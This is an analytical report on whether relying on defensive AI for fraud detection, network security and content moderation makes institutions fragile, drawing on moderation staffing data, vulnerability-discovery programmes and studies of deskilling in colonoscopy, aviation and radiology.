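# Dependence on Defensive AI as a Source of Fragility

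## What defensive AI does and what it means to depend on it

Defensive AI means machine-learning systems that detect, block or repair harm caused by others, such as payment fraud, intrusion into computer networks or abusive content. Banks, network operators and online platforms rely on these systems for much of their everyday protection. This report examines the claim that such dependence creates its own fragility, because human skill and backup procedures decay while many institutions come to share the same points of failure.

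Fragility here means exposure to rare, large losses when a component fails, even if everyday losses are low. A bank could lose less to fraud in every ordinary month and still be more fragile than before.

Claims that dependence on defensive AI creates fragility vary widely in strength. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause civilisation-scale disasters, makes the modest claim that AI can help electricity, finance or health care detect and respond to problems, but that dependence on shared automated components can introduce vulnerabilities across otherwise distinct services. The paper adds that simultaneous failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. In its mathematical model, AI used for detection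 and response limits ordinary losses but "feeds the tail" of rare catastrophic ones, and identical AI monitors share the uniformity they are meant to watch for. These results depend on the model's assumptions.

### One card payment

Suppose someone uses a card at two in the morning to buy £240 headphones from a foreign web shop. The card issuer's system receives the amount, the merchant, the time and the cardholder's recent spending. A model trained on past transactions turns these data into a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, treats this score as the probability of fraud given the data.

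A set of rules then decides what happens to the payment. In the *ARMS* set-up, each rule pairs a condition with an action: accept, alert or decline. One rule might accept any payment that scores below 0.5, while another might raise an alert for any payment above a certain amount, whatever its score. The cut-off in such a rule is called the threshold. A single payment can trigger rules that contradict one another, so each rule has a priority. Staff can also switch any rule on or off at any time. If this issuer accepts payments that score below 0.5 and declines only those above 0.9, the headphones purchase falls in between and the system raises an alert.

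Banks handle the alert differently. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the alert goes to the customer first. If the customer doesn't respond, a fraud specialist reviews internal and external data and past patterns, and may contact the account owner.

Specialists are always few relative to the number of payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system designed to raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators label each alert as fraud or genuine, and part of the model trains on those labels, which the paper describes as very important for keeping up with changing fraud patterns. Investigators therefore decide the doubtful cases and also supply some of the labels the model learns from. A bank that cut its investigators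 would quickly notice that doubtful cases were not being decided, but it might not notice for months that the model was falling behind new kinds of fraud.

Intrusion detection follows the same pattern. The system scores network traffic and logins by how unusual they are or how closely they resemble known attacks. If the score is high, it automatically blocks the connection or isolates the machine, and security analysts handle the remaining cases. Similarly, a content filter estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, removes posts with high scores, and leaves unclear cases to moderators.

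Newer systems take on some of that remaining human work. *FAA Framework* (2025) tests a card-fraud investigation agent that runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The agent plans the inquiry, collects data, draws charts and analyses them. The test included the borderline cases where a leading detection model is least confident and a bank would normally want a person. In network defence, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* lists monitoring, triage, response and patching (repairing flaws in software) among the tasks that autonomous agents can take over. TikTok said in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it was piloting language models to make moderation faster and more accurate.

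### How much of the work is automatic

Platforms publish the clearest numbers on reliance on defensive AI. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them with no human review, according to the company's transparency report, as cited in Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The figure doesn't cover harmful posts that stayed up. TikTok's moderation is more distinctive than that of most platforms, but heavy automation isn't unique to it. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, found that the vast majority took effect automatically.

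Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a figure of 58% for fraud detection among uses of AI at pilot stage or beyond, which counts a firm with one small trial the same as a firm that screens every payment. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published a survey in October 2026 that covered autonomy. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains that most agents make recommendations and a human decides, and that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take actions such as initiating payments, even counting planned deployments. The 2%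 doesn't measure how automated fraud control is, because an ordinary scoring model with a decline rule can stop a card without human approval and wouldn't be considered an agent with broad autonomy.

There appears to be no comparable public number for network defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists large-scale anomaly detection, malware classification and the prevention of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) as ways AI can support cyber defence, but it does not give AI's share of the work for any of them. Claims about how far security teams already depend on AI therefore have less evidence behind them than similar claims about platforms.

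### Two kinds of error, and two ways to break

A false positive is a genuine payment, login or post that the system treats as harmful. A miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and because harm is rare, most alerts are false even when the system is accurate. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. It raises 900 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones. About 85% of the alerts are false, but the model has cut the number of payments to review from a million to fewer than 6,000. A team sized to review 6,000 payments could not review the million.

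HeadTopics' *UK Finance Fraud Losses Surge 25% Amid Tech Sector Accountability Demands* (2026) reports that the UK banking industry prevented more than £810 million of unauthorised fraud (payments that the account holder never approved) in the first half of 2026 and lost £343.5 million to it. By value, the banks' defences stopped roughly 70% of the total and missed the rest. These figures cover all of the banks' controls, and AI's share can't be separated out.

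Platforms publish more about false positives than about misses. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct. If the same rate held for the roughly 98 million automated removals of the following half-year, about 2.3 million of those were mistakes. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. These figures don't measure misses, which are harder to count because people can complain when their videos are removed, but a harmful video that nobody flags isn't recorded.

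Those errors occur while the system is running. If the scoring model stops returning scores, the bank still has to decide whether to approve the headphones purchase. It can approve everything (failing open), which misses every fraud, or decline everything (failing closed), which makes every honest customer a false positive. Network operators face the same choice between passing all traffic and cutting the connection, and platforms between publishing every post and holding every post. There is usually a middle course. The bank could switch to rules that don't need a score, such as declining foreign purchases above £100 at night, if someone has written them and kept them current. None of these options helps if the model keeps returning scores that are wrong, because the rest of the pipeline then gets no signal of a failure.

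### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most developed case for defensive AI as public policy. It argues that controlling which AI systems exist, and who gets them, becomes harder as training gets cheaper, so society should also adapt, a term borrowed from climate policy. The paper traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or costlier. Defence reduces the chance that the use succeeds when it does happen. Remedy limits the wider impact once the initial harm has occurred.

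Their running example is phishing aimed at particular employees. A company can avoid some of these attacks by making staff contact details harder to find, and can defend itself with training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Bernardi's companion post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds better spam filters as a defence and compensation for victims as a remedy.

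Defensive AI sits mostly in the middle category. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments give AI companies incentives to build it and to provide access to it. They reason that the most capable systems are more advanced than the widely available ones, so defenders with early access could find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They also list redundancy as a remedy in their example of terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

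A leading argument for defensive AI already includes backups, such as a hospital generator that keeps the hospital running after an attack gets through. Its framework has no separate category for backups that keep the defence itself running, such as spare investigators who can screen payments while the model is down. The paper mentions overreliance on AI and "human enfeeblement" in a different example, about AI decision-makers, but its recommendation to use defensive AI carries no such warning. It also states that its examples are meant to illustrate the framework, not to argue for the merits of any particular measure.

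### Use without dependence

An organisation can use AI heavily without depending on it. Three quantities distinguish heavy use from dependence. Each is an expected yearly loss from the attacks the defence is meant to stop, with the level of attack held the same across all three.

- L0 is the loss before adoption, with the people and rules that the organisation had at the time.
- L1 is the loss with the AI working.
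- L2 is the loss when the AI is gone from an organisation that has adjusted to it. It is a yearly rate, even if the outage lasts a day.

The benefit of the AI is L0 − L1. The added fragility is L2 − L0, and an organisation is dependent when that difference is above zero.

Imagine two banks, again with invented numbers. Both lost £10 million a year to fraud before they adopted AI and lose £4 million with it. The first kept its investigators in practice and its rules up to date, so without the AI it would go back to losing £10 million. The second let both lapse and would lose £16 million. If the AI stops, the first bank loses only the benefit of the AI, so its added fragility is zero. The second bank's is £6 million a year, the increase over its losses before AI. Measuring the increase from L1 (£4 million here) instead counts the lost benefit as fragility, which makes every useful defence look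 dangerous.

L2 can also be lower than L0. If an AI system finds and repairs flaws in a bank's software, the repairs remain after the system is gone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* advises using defensive AI to remove weaknesses in advance, and these lasting repairs are one reason to take that advice seriously, even if one doubts the theorems behind it.

The definition of L2 depends heavily on the words "has adjusted to it". According to Drecksler, TikTok had 6,354 human moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026. This drop looks like adjustment, but it doesn't give a value for L2, because headcount alone can't show how well the remaining moderators would cope without the filters, or how well 6,354 would have.

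How much dependence should worry anyone depends on how long the AI is likely to be missing. If it is unavailable for a share p of the year, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L1 + p × L2. Adoption still beats the old arrangement as long as

p < (L0 − L1) / (L2 − L1).

For the second bank the right-hand side is 6/12, so adopting the AI would leave the bank worse off only if the AI were down for more than half the year. Modest dependence is therefore a poor reason to refuse the technology. If L2 were £400 million a year, the limit would fall to about 1.5%, or five and a half days a year. The fragility argument holds only if L2 is that large, or if outages hit many institutions at once and do damage that doesn't show up in any single bank's average.

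### Why the level of attack must stay fixed

Because attacks are growing, before-and-after comparisons can mislead. UK reports of investment fraud that mention suspected AI use rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to ABC Money's *FCA warns a third of UK adults have seen AI investment promotions* (2026), although some of the rise may come from victims who now think to mention AI. In the first half of 2026, UK banks also recorded 138,345 cases of criminals tricking people into sending money themselves, 25% more than a year earlier, according to figures on HeadTopics.

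Suppose a bank lost £10 million in the year before it adopted AI. Two years later attacks have doubled, the AI fails, and losses run at £24 million a year. The bank's old team, at full strength, would have lost perhaps £20 million against the new volume of attacks. So £10 million of the £14 million increase comes from the growth in attacks, and only £4 million from eroded capacity. Attributing the whole increase to dependence would overstate its cost. If attacks had fallen, a simple comparison of losses could understate it, because a badly weakened team might lose no more than the old one did.

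Bernardi and colleagues similarly define adaptation as reducing harm while the AI capabilities in circulation, and their spread, stay the same. For L0, L1 and L2, both the kind and the number of attacks should be held constant. Losses to unauthorised payments in the UK fell by 2% in the first half of 2026 while scams that work by persuasion rose, which suggests that criminals were shifting towards deceiving customers and away from the controls they found hardest to beat. An old team that was good at spotting stolen cards might do badly against that mix without having lost any skill.

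Criminals may also attack more once they learn that a filter is down. A bank should plan for those extra attacks as a cost of an outage, but they belong in a separate count from L2 − L0 because they would have hit a well-practised team too. Nobody observes L0 at today's level of attack, because hardly any bank keeps its old defence running beside the new one. Someone has to estimate it, for example by replaying recent attacks against a team that works without the AI and comparing the result with what a team in full practice would catch.

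## Why organisations come to rely on defensive AI

Organisations usually adopt defensive AI because it stops harm that their earlier defences missed. The US Treasury uses machine learning to spot cheque fraud in near real time and to recover suspect payments from banks faster. Miskell (2026), in *Statement of Renata Miskell*, told a congressional subcommittee that the department had prevented and recovered more than $1.9 billion of cheque fraud this way in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 combined. Government Executive (2024) gives $1 billion for fiscal 2024, which leaves about $0.9 billion for fiscal 2025 if the Treasury counted both years the same way. For comparison, all of the Treasury's work against fraud and improper payments brought in $652.7 million in fiscal 2023.

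Some official totals are larger but mix machine learning with simpler tools. The US Treasury's *Do Not Pay* page gives $11.7 billion for fiscal 2025, which includes results from a service that checks payees against government databases, such as death records. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th October 2025* (2025) records a UK minister telling Parliament that the government had prevented £480 million of fraud against the public purse in the year to April 2025, and crediting AI and data-matching together. Even the $1.9 billion probably overstates the benefit L0 − L1, because the Treasury's older checks would have caught some of the same cheques.

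In software, defenders gain by finding flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can repair critical software before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. By May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The project has since added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

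Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs lag far behind discoveries. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. By May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 had patches. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September for the security vendor VulnCheck and counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes.

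In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch would put those users at risk. Mozilla's 271 repairs are better evidence of a benefit than any of the totals, because they made the browser safer regardless of how the other flaws are counted.

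### From useful tool to fixture

The argument that gains like these turn into reliance has five steps:

1. The AI catches more than the existing process did, at a lower cost per case.
2. The organisation handles more work with fewer reviewers.
3. Attackers automate as well, so attacks become faster or more numerous.
4. The old process could no longer cope, even at its former strength.
5. Removing the AI becomes unaffordable.

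Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has 50 fraud investigators who each review 20 suspicious payments a day, or 1,000 in total. The bank adopts an AI agent that settles 600 of these on its own, and the bank keeps 20 investigators to review the other 400. Over the next few years, business grows and criminals automate, which raises the number of suspicious payments to 3,000 a day, but the AI has improved and still leaves only 400 for people. If the bank switched the AI off, its 20 investigators could review only about 13% of the payments. Reviewing them all by hand would take 150 investigators, so the bank would have to hire 130 more.

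Only 30 of those 130 would replace people the bank let go. The other 100 would be needed to handle the growth in cases, even if the bank had kept all 50 of its investigators. So an organisation can be unable to give up its AI and still not be dependent on it in the sense defined earlier, which compares losses at the same level of attack. The 30 missing investigators add to L2 − L0, as does any loss of skill among the remaining 20, but the other 100 don't. The distinction matters little during an outage, because 2,600 payments a day would go unreviewed whatever the cause of the shortage.

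### How much pressure comes from attackers

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, jointly warned business leaders that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and keeps shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence within months. They concluded that defenders must use AI because adversaries already use it to move faster.

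The agencies gave no measurements, and the available data only partly support what they say. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attackers used the flaw before a patch existed. Almost all of the fall came by 2024, and Mandiant doesn't attribute it to AI. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures.

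*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation, counting only flaws that attackers went on to exploit. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of these flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, which gave defenders far more to patch, but the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%.

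Some of the extra patching comes from the defenders' own AI. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos is adding to an already overloaded system, and some maintainers have asked the company to report flaws more slowly. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Defensive AI can therefore help overwhelm the manual patching it was meant to support, which gives organisations another reason to automate. This effect may still be small. Garrity could attribute only 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery, while his figures imply that roughly 35,000 were published in the first half of 2026 alone. AI may have helped find more, since many finders may not mention using it.

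What happens after a break-in is better evidence that manual defence is falling behind. Criminal groups often specialise, so one breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, Kutscher reports, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst who left a minor alert for an hour could often still have acted before the hand-off in 2022, but would usually be too late now. Attackers didn't need AI to speed up the hand-off, and defenders may not need it to respond, since a simple automated rule can cut off an infected machine within seconds.

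### Basic security before AI tools

The Five Eyes agencies put basic security before the use of AI in defence. They advise organisations first to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, patch faster, replace software that no longer receives updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse the response to a breach. They write that success "will not come from having the most tools" and that resilience can't depend on a single technology. They also want organisations to use AI to strengthen defence, not merely to become more efficient. In the five-step sequence, the pursuit of efficiency leads an organisation to cut reviewers.

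Anthropic, which sells AI security tools, advises network defenders to take basic measures such as secure default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs. These improve security without depending on any one patch arriving in time, which matters if attackers often strike before a patch exists.

The order also affects how much a firm comes to rely on AI. If the firm takes an old server off the internet, the AI has fewer attacks to catch, and the server stays off the internet even if the AI fails. If the firm leaves the server exposed and buys an AI tool to watch it, the firm may be just as safe on an ordinary day, but it now has to keep the tool running.

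### Moderation jobs: completed cuts and announced plans

Evidence of falling staff numbers is strongest for online platforms. The number of TikTok moderators in the EU has fallen by 41% since October 2024. infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* reports the loss of about 300 moderation jobs in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany during 2025.

TikTok's London cuts took longer than some accounts suggest. infoLibre dates the dismissal of 300 people there to 22 August 2025, but *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (Nation.Cymru, 2025) described more than 400 London jobs as "at risk" that November. *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026), citing The Independent, reports that more than 400 trust and safety staff had left by July 2026.

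Other cuts were still plans when news outlets reported them. In July 2026 TikTok proposed further cuts in Ireland. The total was 667 jobs, or 40% of its Irish workforce, according to infoLibre, but about 300 according to Moise, with hundreds of new specialist posts to be created in Dublin. According to KYS DC's *DMV LOCAL RECAP*, TikTok also announced about 250 layoffs in the US and the closure of its Nashville office, where some of its moderators worked.

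Meta (2026) said in March that it would rely less on outside moderation contractors "over the next few years" as it introduced AI systems that had consistently done better than its current methods. It said people would still review content, RTÉ reported. Three months later, the Financial Times described a much faster plan to replace more than 90% of human review for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*. Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor in Ireland, had announced 720 redundancies that spring, infoLibre reports.

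Meta employees told The Guardian that layoffs had shrunk some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Meta replied that in its tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better than people on average and still do worse in languages that make up a small part of the test.

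AI is also only one reason for these cuts. Agency workers in other countries were to replace some of the London moderators, according to a Sky News story carried by Radio Royal. Lo reported in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* that when TikTok cut jobs again in July 2026, it spoke of centralising its workforce in a few hubs and did not attribute the layoffs to AI moderation. A company that moves moderation to a cheaper country still has people who can do the work without AI, though they may know less about British slang or politics.

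### Replacing reviewers or covering new ground

Much defensive AI does work that nobody was doing before. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. If the AI failed, a user whose language Meta had never covered would be no worse off than before Meta introduced it, so the AI benefits that user without adding fragility.

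Project Glasswing has increased the demand for reviewers. Its AI model finds possible flaws quickly, but a person has to reproduce each one, judge its severity and report it to the maintainer, who then has to design a patch. Anthropic calls this human work the bottleneck. If the model became unavailable, the repairs would remain, and the people who made them would have gained practice.

The first two steps therefore don't always occur together. An organisation can catch more with AI and keep its staff, or even need more. TikTok's EU figures show automation alongside a shrinking workforce, but they don't show how much of the moderators' work the AI took over.

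The last two steps remain inferences. None of the organisations described here has switched off its AI and tried to go back to its old process, so nobody has seen that process fail or learned what it would cost to rebuild. For fraud and moderation, it is reasonable to infer that the old process would fail, because a smaller team can't review everything that a filter now handles. The cost of rebuilding is less clear. About 400 of the 720 people losing their jobs at Covalen had worked there for less than two years, according to infoLibre, which suggests that contractors are used to hiring and training moderators quickly. Specialists would be harder to replace. The jobs threatened by the TikTok cuts in Dublin include those of people who write the rules and people who handle child abuse and violent extremism, according to a trade union's open letter quoted by infoLibre.

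British MPs asked TikTok for evidence that its cuts would not expose users to more harm. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said the company had "come up empty", Nation.Cymru reported. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for estimating L2 for TikTok, though this doesn't prove that users are worse off.

### When security posts were already empty

One argument in network security is that relying on AI does little harm because many teams can't fill all their posts. Take another invented case, a team with ten posts and six analysts. Its losses before AI, L0, already reflect the four vacancies. If AI does the work of the missing four and the six analysts carry on as before, an outage puts the team back where it was before AI. Its losses during the outage, L2, equal L0, so the team has gained protection without becoming more fragile.

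The argument is sound as long as the six stay in practice and the firm replaces those who leave. It weakens if the AI takes over the routine alerts that new analysts learn from and the firm stops hiring beginners. Two of the six might then retire within five years with nobody trained to replace them, and L2 would rise above L0 even though the firm had never dismissed anyone.

The moderation figures don't show whether AI is reducing junior hiring in security. A fair test would compare entry-level hiring at firms that adopted AI security tools with hiring at similar firms that didn't, because a tight budget can also stop a firm from taking on beginners. The shortage of people to check Glasswing's findings gives firms a reason to hire more security staff, but firms rarely give beginners the job of confirming a subtle flaw in a cryptography library.

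## How human detection skills weaken

A bank can keep all its fraud investigators and still lose some of their skills. Bainbridge (1983) gave an early explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants where computers had taken over work once done by hand. She argued that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases and removes the practice they need to handle them.

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, and they must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

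Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator may also know little about the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. And operators tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

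Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the plant is beyond control.

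Bainbridge also noted that the people supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most investment in operator training.

Fraud teams fit this description only partly. An investigator who reviews the alerts a model can't settle practises on difficult cases every day, unlike an operator monitoring an automated plant. In an outage, many of the extra payments to review would be ones the model used to settle easily, so the main problem would be their number. Bainbridge's argument applies more fully when an AI agent also investigates the doubtful cases and people only approve its conclusions.

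### Decay, failure to learn and automation bias

AI can weaken human detection through three processes:

- **Decay** is the loss of a skill that someone once had, through lack of practice.
- **Failure to learn** means that a newcomer never acquires the skill, because the machine does the work that would have taught it.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept the machine's output without enough independent checking. It operates while the machine is running, and the person's own skill may be intact.

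Skill decay and failure to learn raise L2, the losses an organisation suffers when its AI is gone. Automation bias raises L1, the losses while the AI is running, because people let more of its mistakes through. Automation bias therefore doesn't create dependence in the sense used here, but it makes a model more dangerous when it is wrong and shows no sign of a fault.

The remedies differ too. Practice can restore a skill that has decayed, but someone who never learned it needs full training. Switching off the AI removes its bad suggestions at once, though people may take longer to resume searching carefully for themselves.

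### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. As in fraud control, a person judges what the AI flags, and a miss usually goes unnoticed at the time.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, whether a patient was examined with AI depended on the date. The study compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

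Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the reason for referral is unknown for more than a third of all patients. Rates also fell most at the centres where they started highest, which can happen when a few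 unusually good months are followed by normal ones.

When doctors used AI in the second period, detection was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, by about 8 percentage points according to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. A change in the patients could explain why detection in the second period was low both with and without AI. So could deskilling, if doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have lowered detection in the comparison groups of earlier trials, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

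Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, and perhaps easier to reverse than a lost skill. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first, which seems too small a drop to erode decades of experience within three months. The data end in March 2022, so they can't show whether detection recovered.

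van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, were among those who wrote to the journal about the findings. The study's authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

### Two studies that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

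| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between doctors, their odds of detection after it was removed were almost the same as before it was introduced (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). For the experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93. The inexperienced doctors' unadjusted rate was higher after the removal than before the introduction, mostly because of which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase.

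The confidence intervals for these ratios begin at 0.79 and 0.76, so the Norwegian data are compatible with a modest loss of skill. They are hard to reconcile with a loss as big as the Polish estimate of 0.69, if large polyps and adenomas are comparable measures. The Polish estimate has a wide interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, so a small loss would be consistent with both studies. The Norwegian design could also hide some missed learning, because the inexperienced doctors did the last phase about 17 months after the first and might have improved over that time without any AI.

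*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period. It analysed 4,712 matched procedures from 2021 to 2023 at one centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

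These three studies provide limited evidence about defensive AI. Doctors in Poland, and presumably at Okumura's centre, kept doing many examinations without AI, and those in Norway worked with it for a few months. A fraud investigator might go years without reviewing a payment unaided, and none of the studies tested anything similar.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates evidence from a single study or a weak design as a "signal" that needs further testing. It appraises the Polish study but not the other two, so the case for skill loss in colonoscopy is even weaker than the review suggests.

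### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator on ordinary flights and on flights where equipment failed. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use and graded their flying.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, they had lost proficiency in some of the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that people learn hand-eye skills by repetition and tend to keep them, as with riding a bike, whereas a cognitive skill requires them to stop and think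 about the situation.

In *Flying the Needles*, by contrast, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both results could be right, because a study of 126 pilots can detect a smaller loss than a study of 16. Automation may not be the only cause, since long-haul crews, who were at the centre of the debate, make only a few flights a month and so get little practice.

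Detecting fraud or an intrusion is mostly mental work, so Casner's results give more reason for concern about investigators' skills than about pilots' manual flying. Working out how an attacker moved from one machine to another is something like navigating without a map. Other skills, such as recognising a familiar type of scam at a glance, may last better because they could be closer to scanning instruments, which the pilots still did well.

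### When people trust a wrong answer

Automation bias has clearer experimental support than skill decay. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it by asking radiologists to sort breast scans into standard categories. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong.

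Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in almost 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct and in less than 20% when it was wrong, Inside Precision Medicine reports. Accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% among radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience, so experience reduced the problem but didn't remove it. These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the baseline is correct suggestions rather than no suggestion. Correct suggestions probably helped some inexperienced radiologists, who might have scored lower without them.

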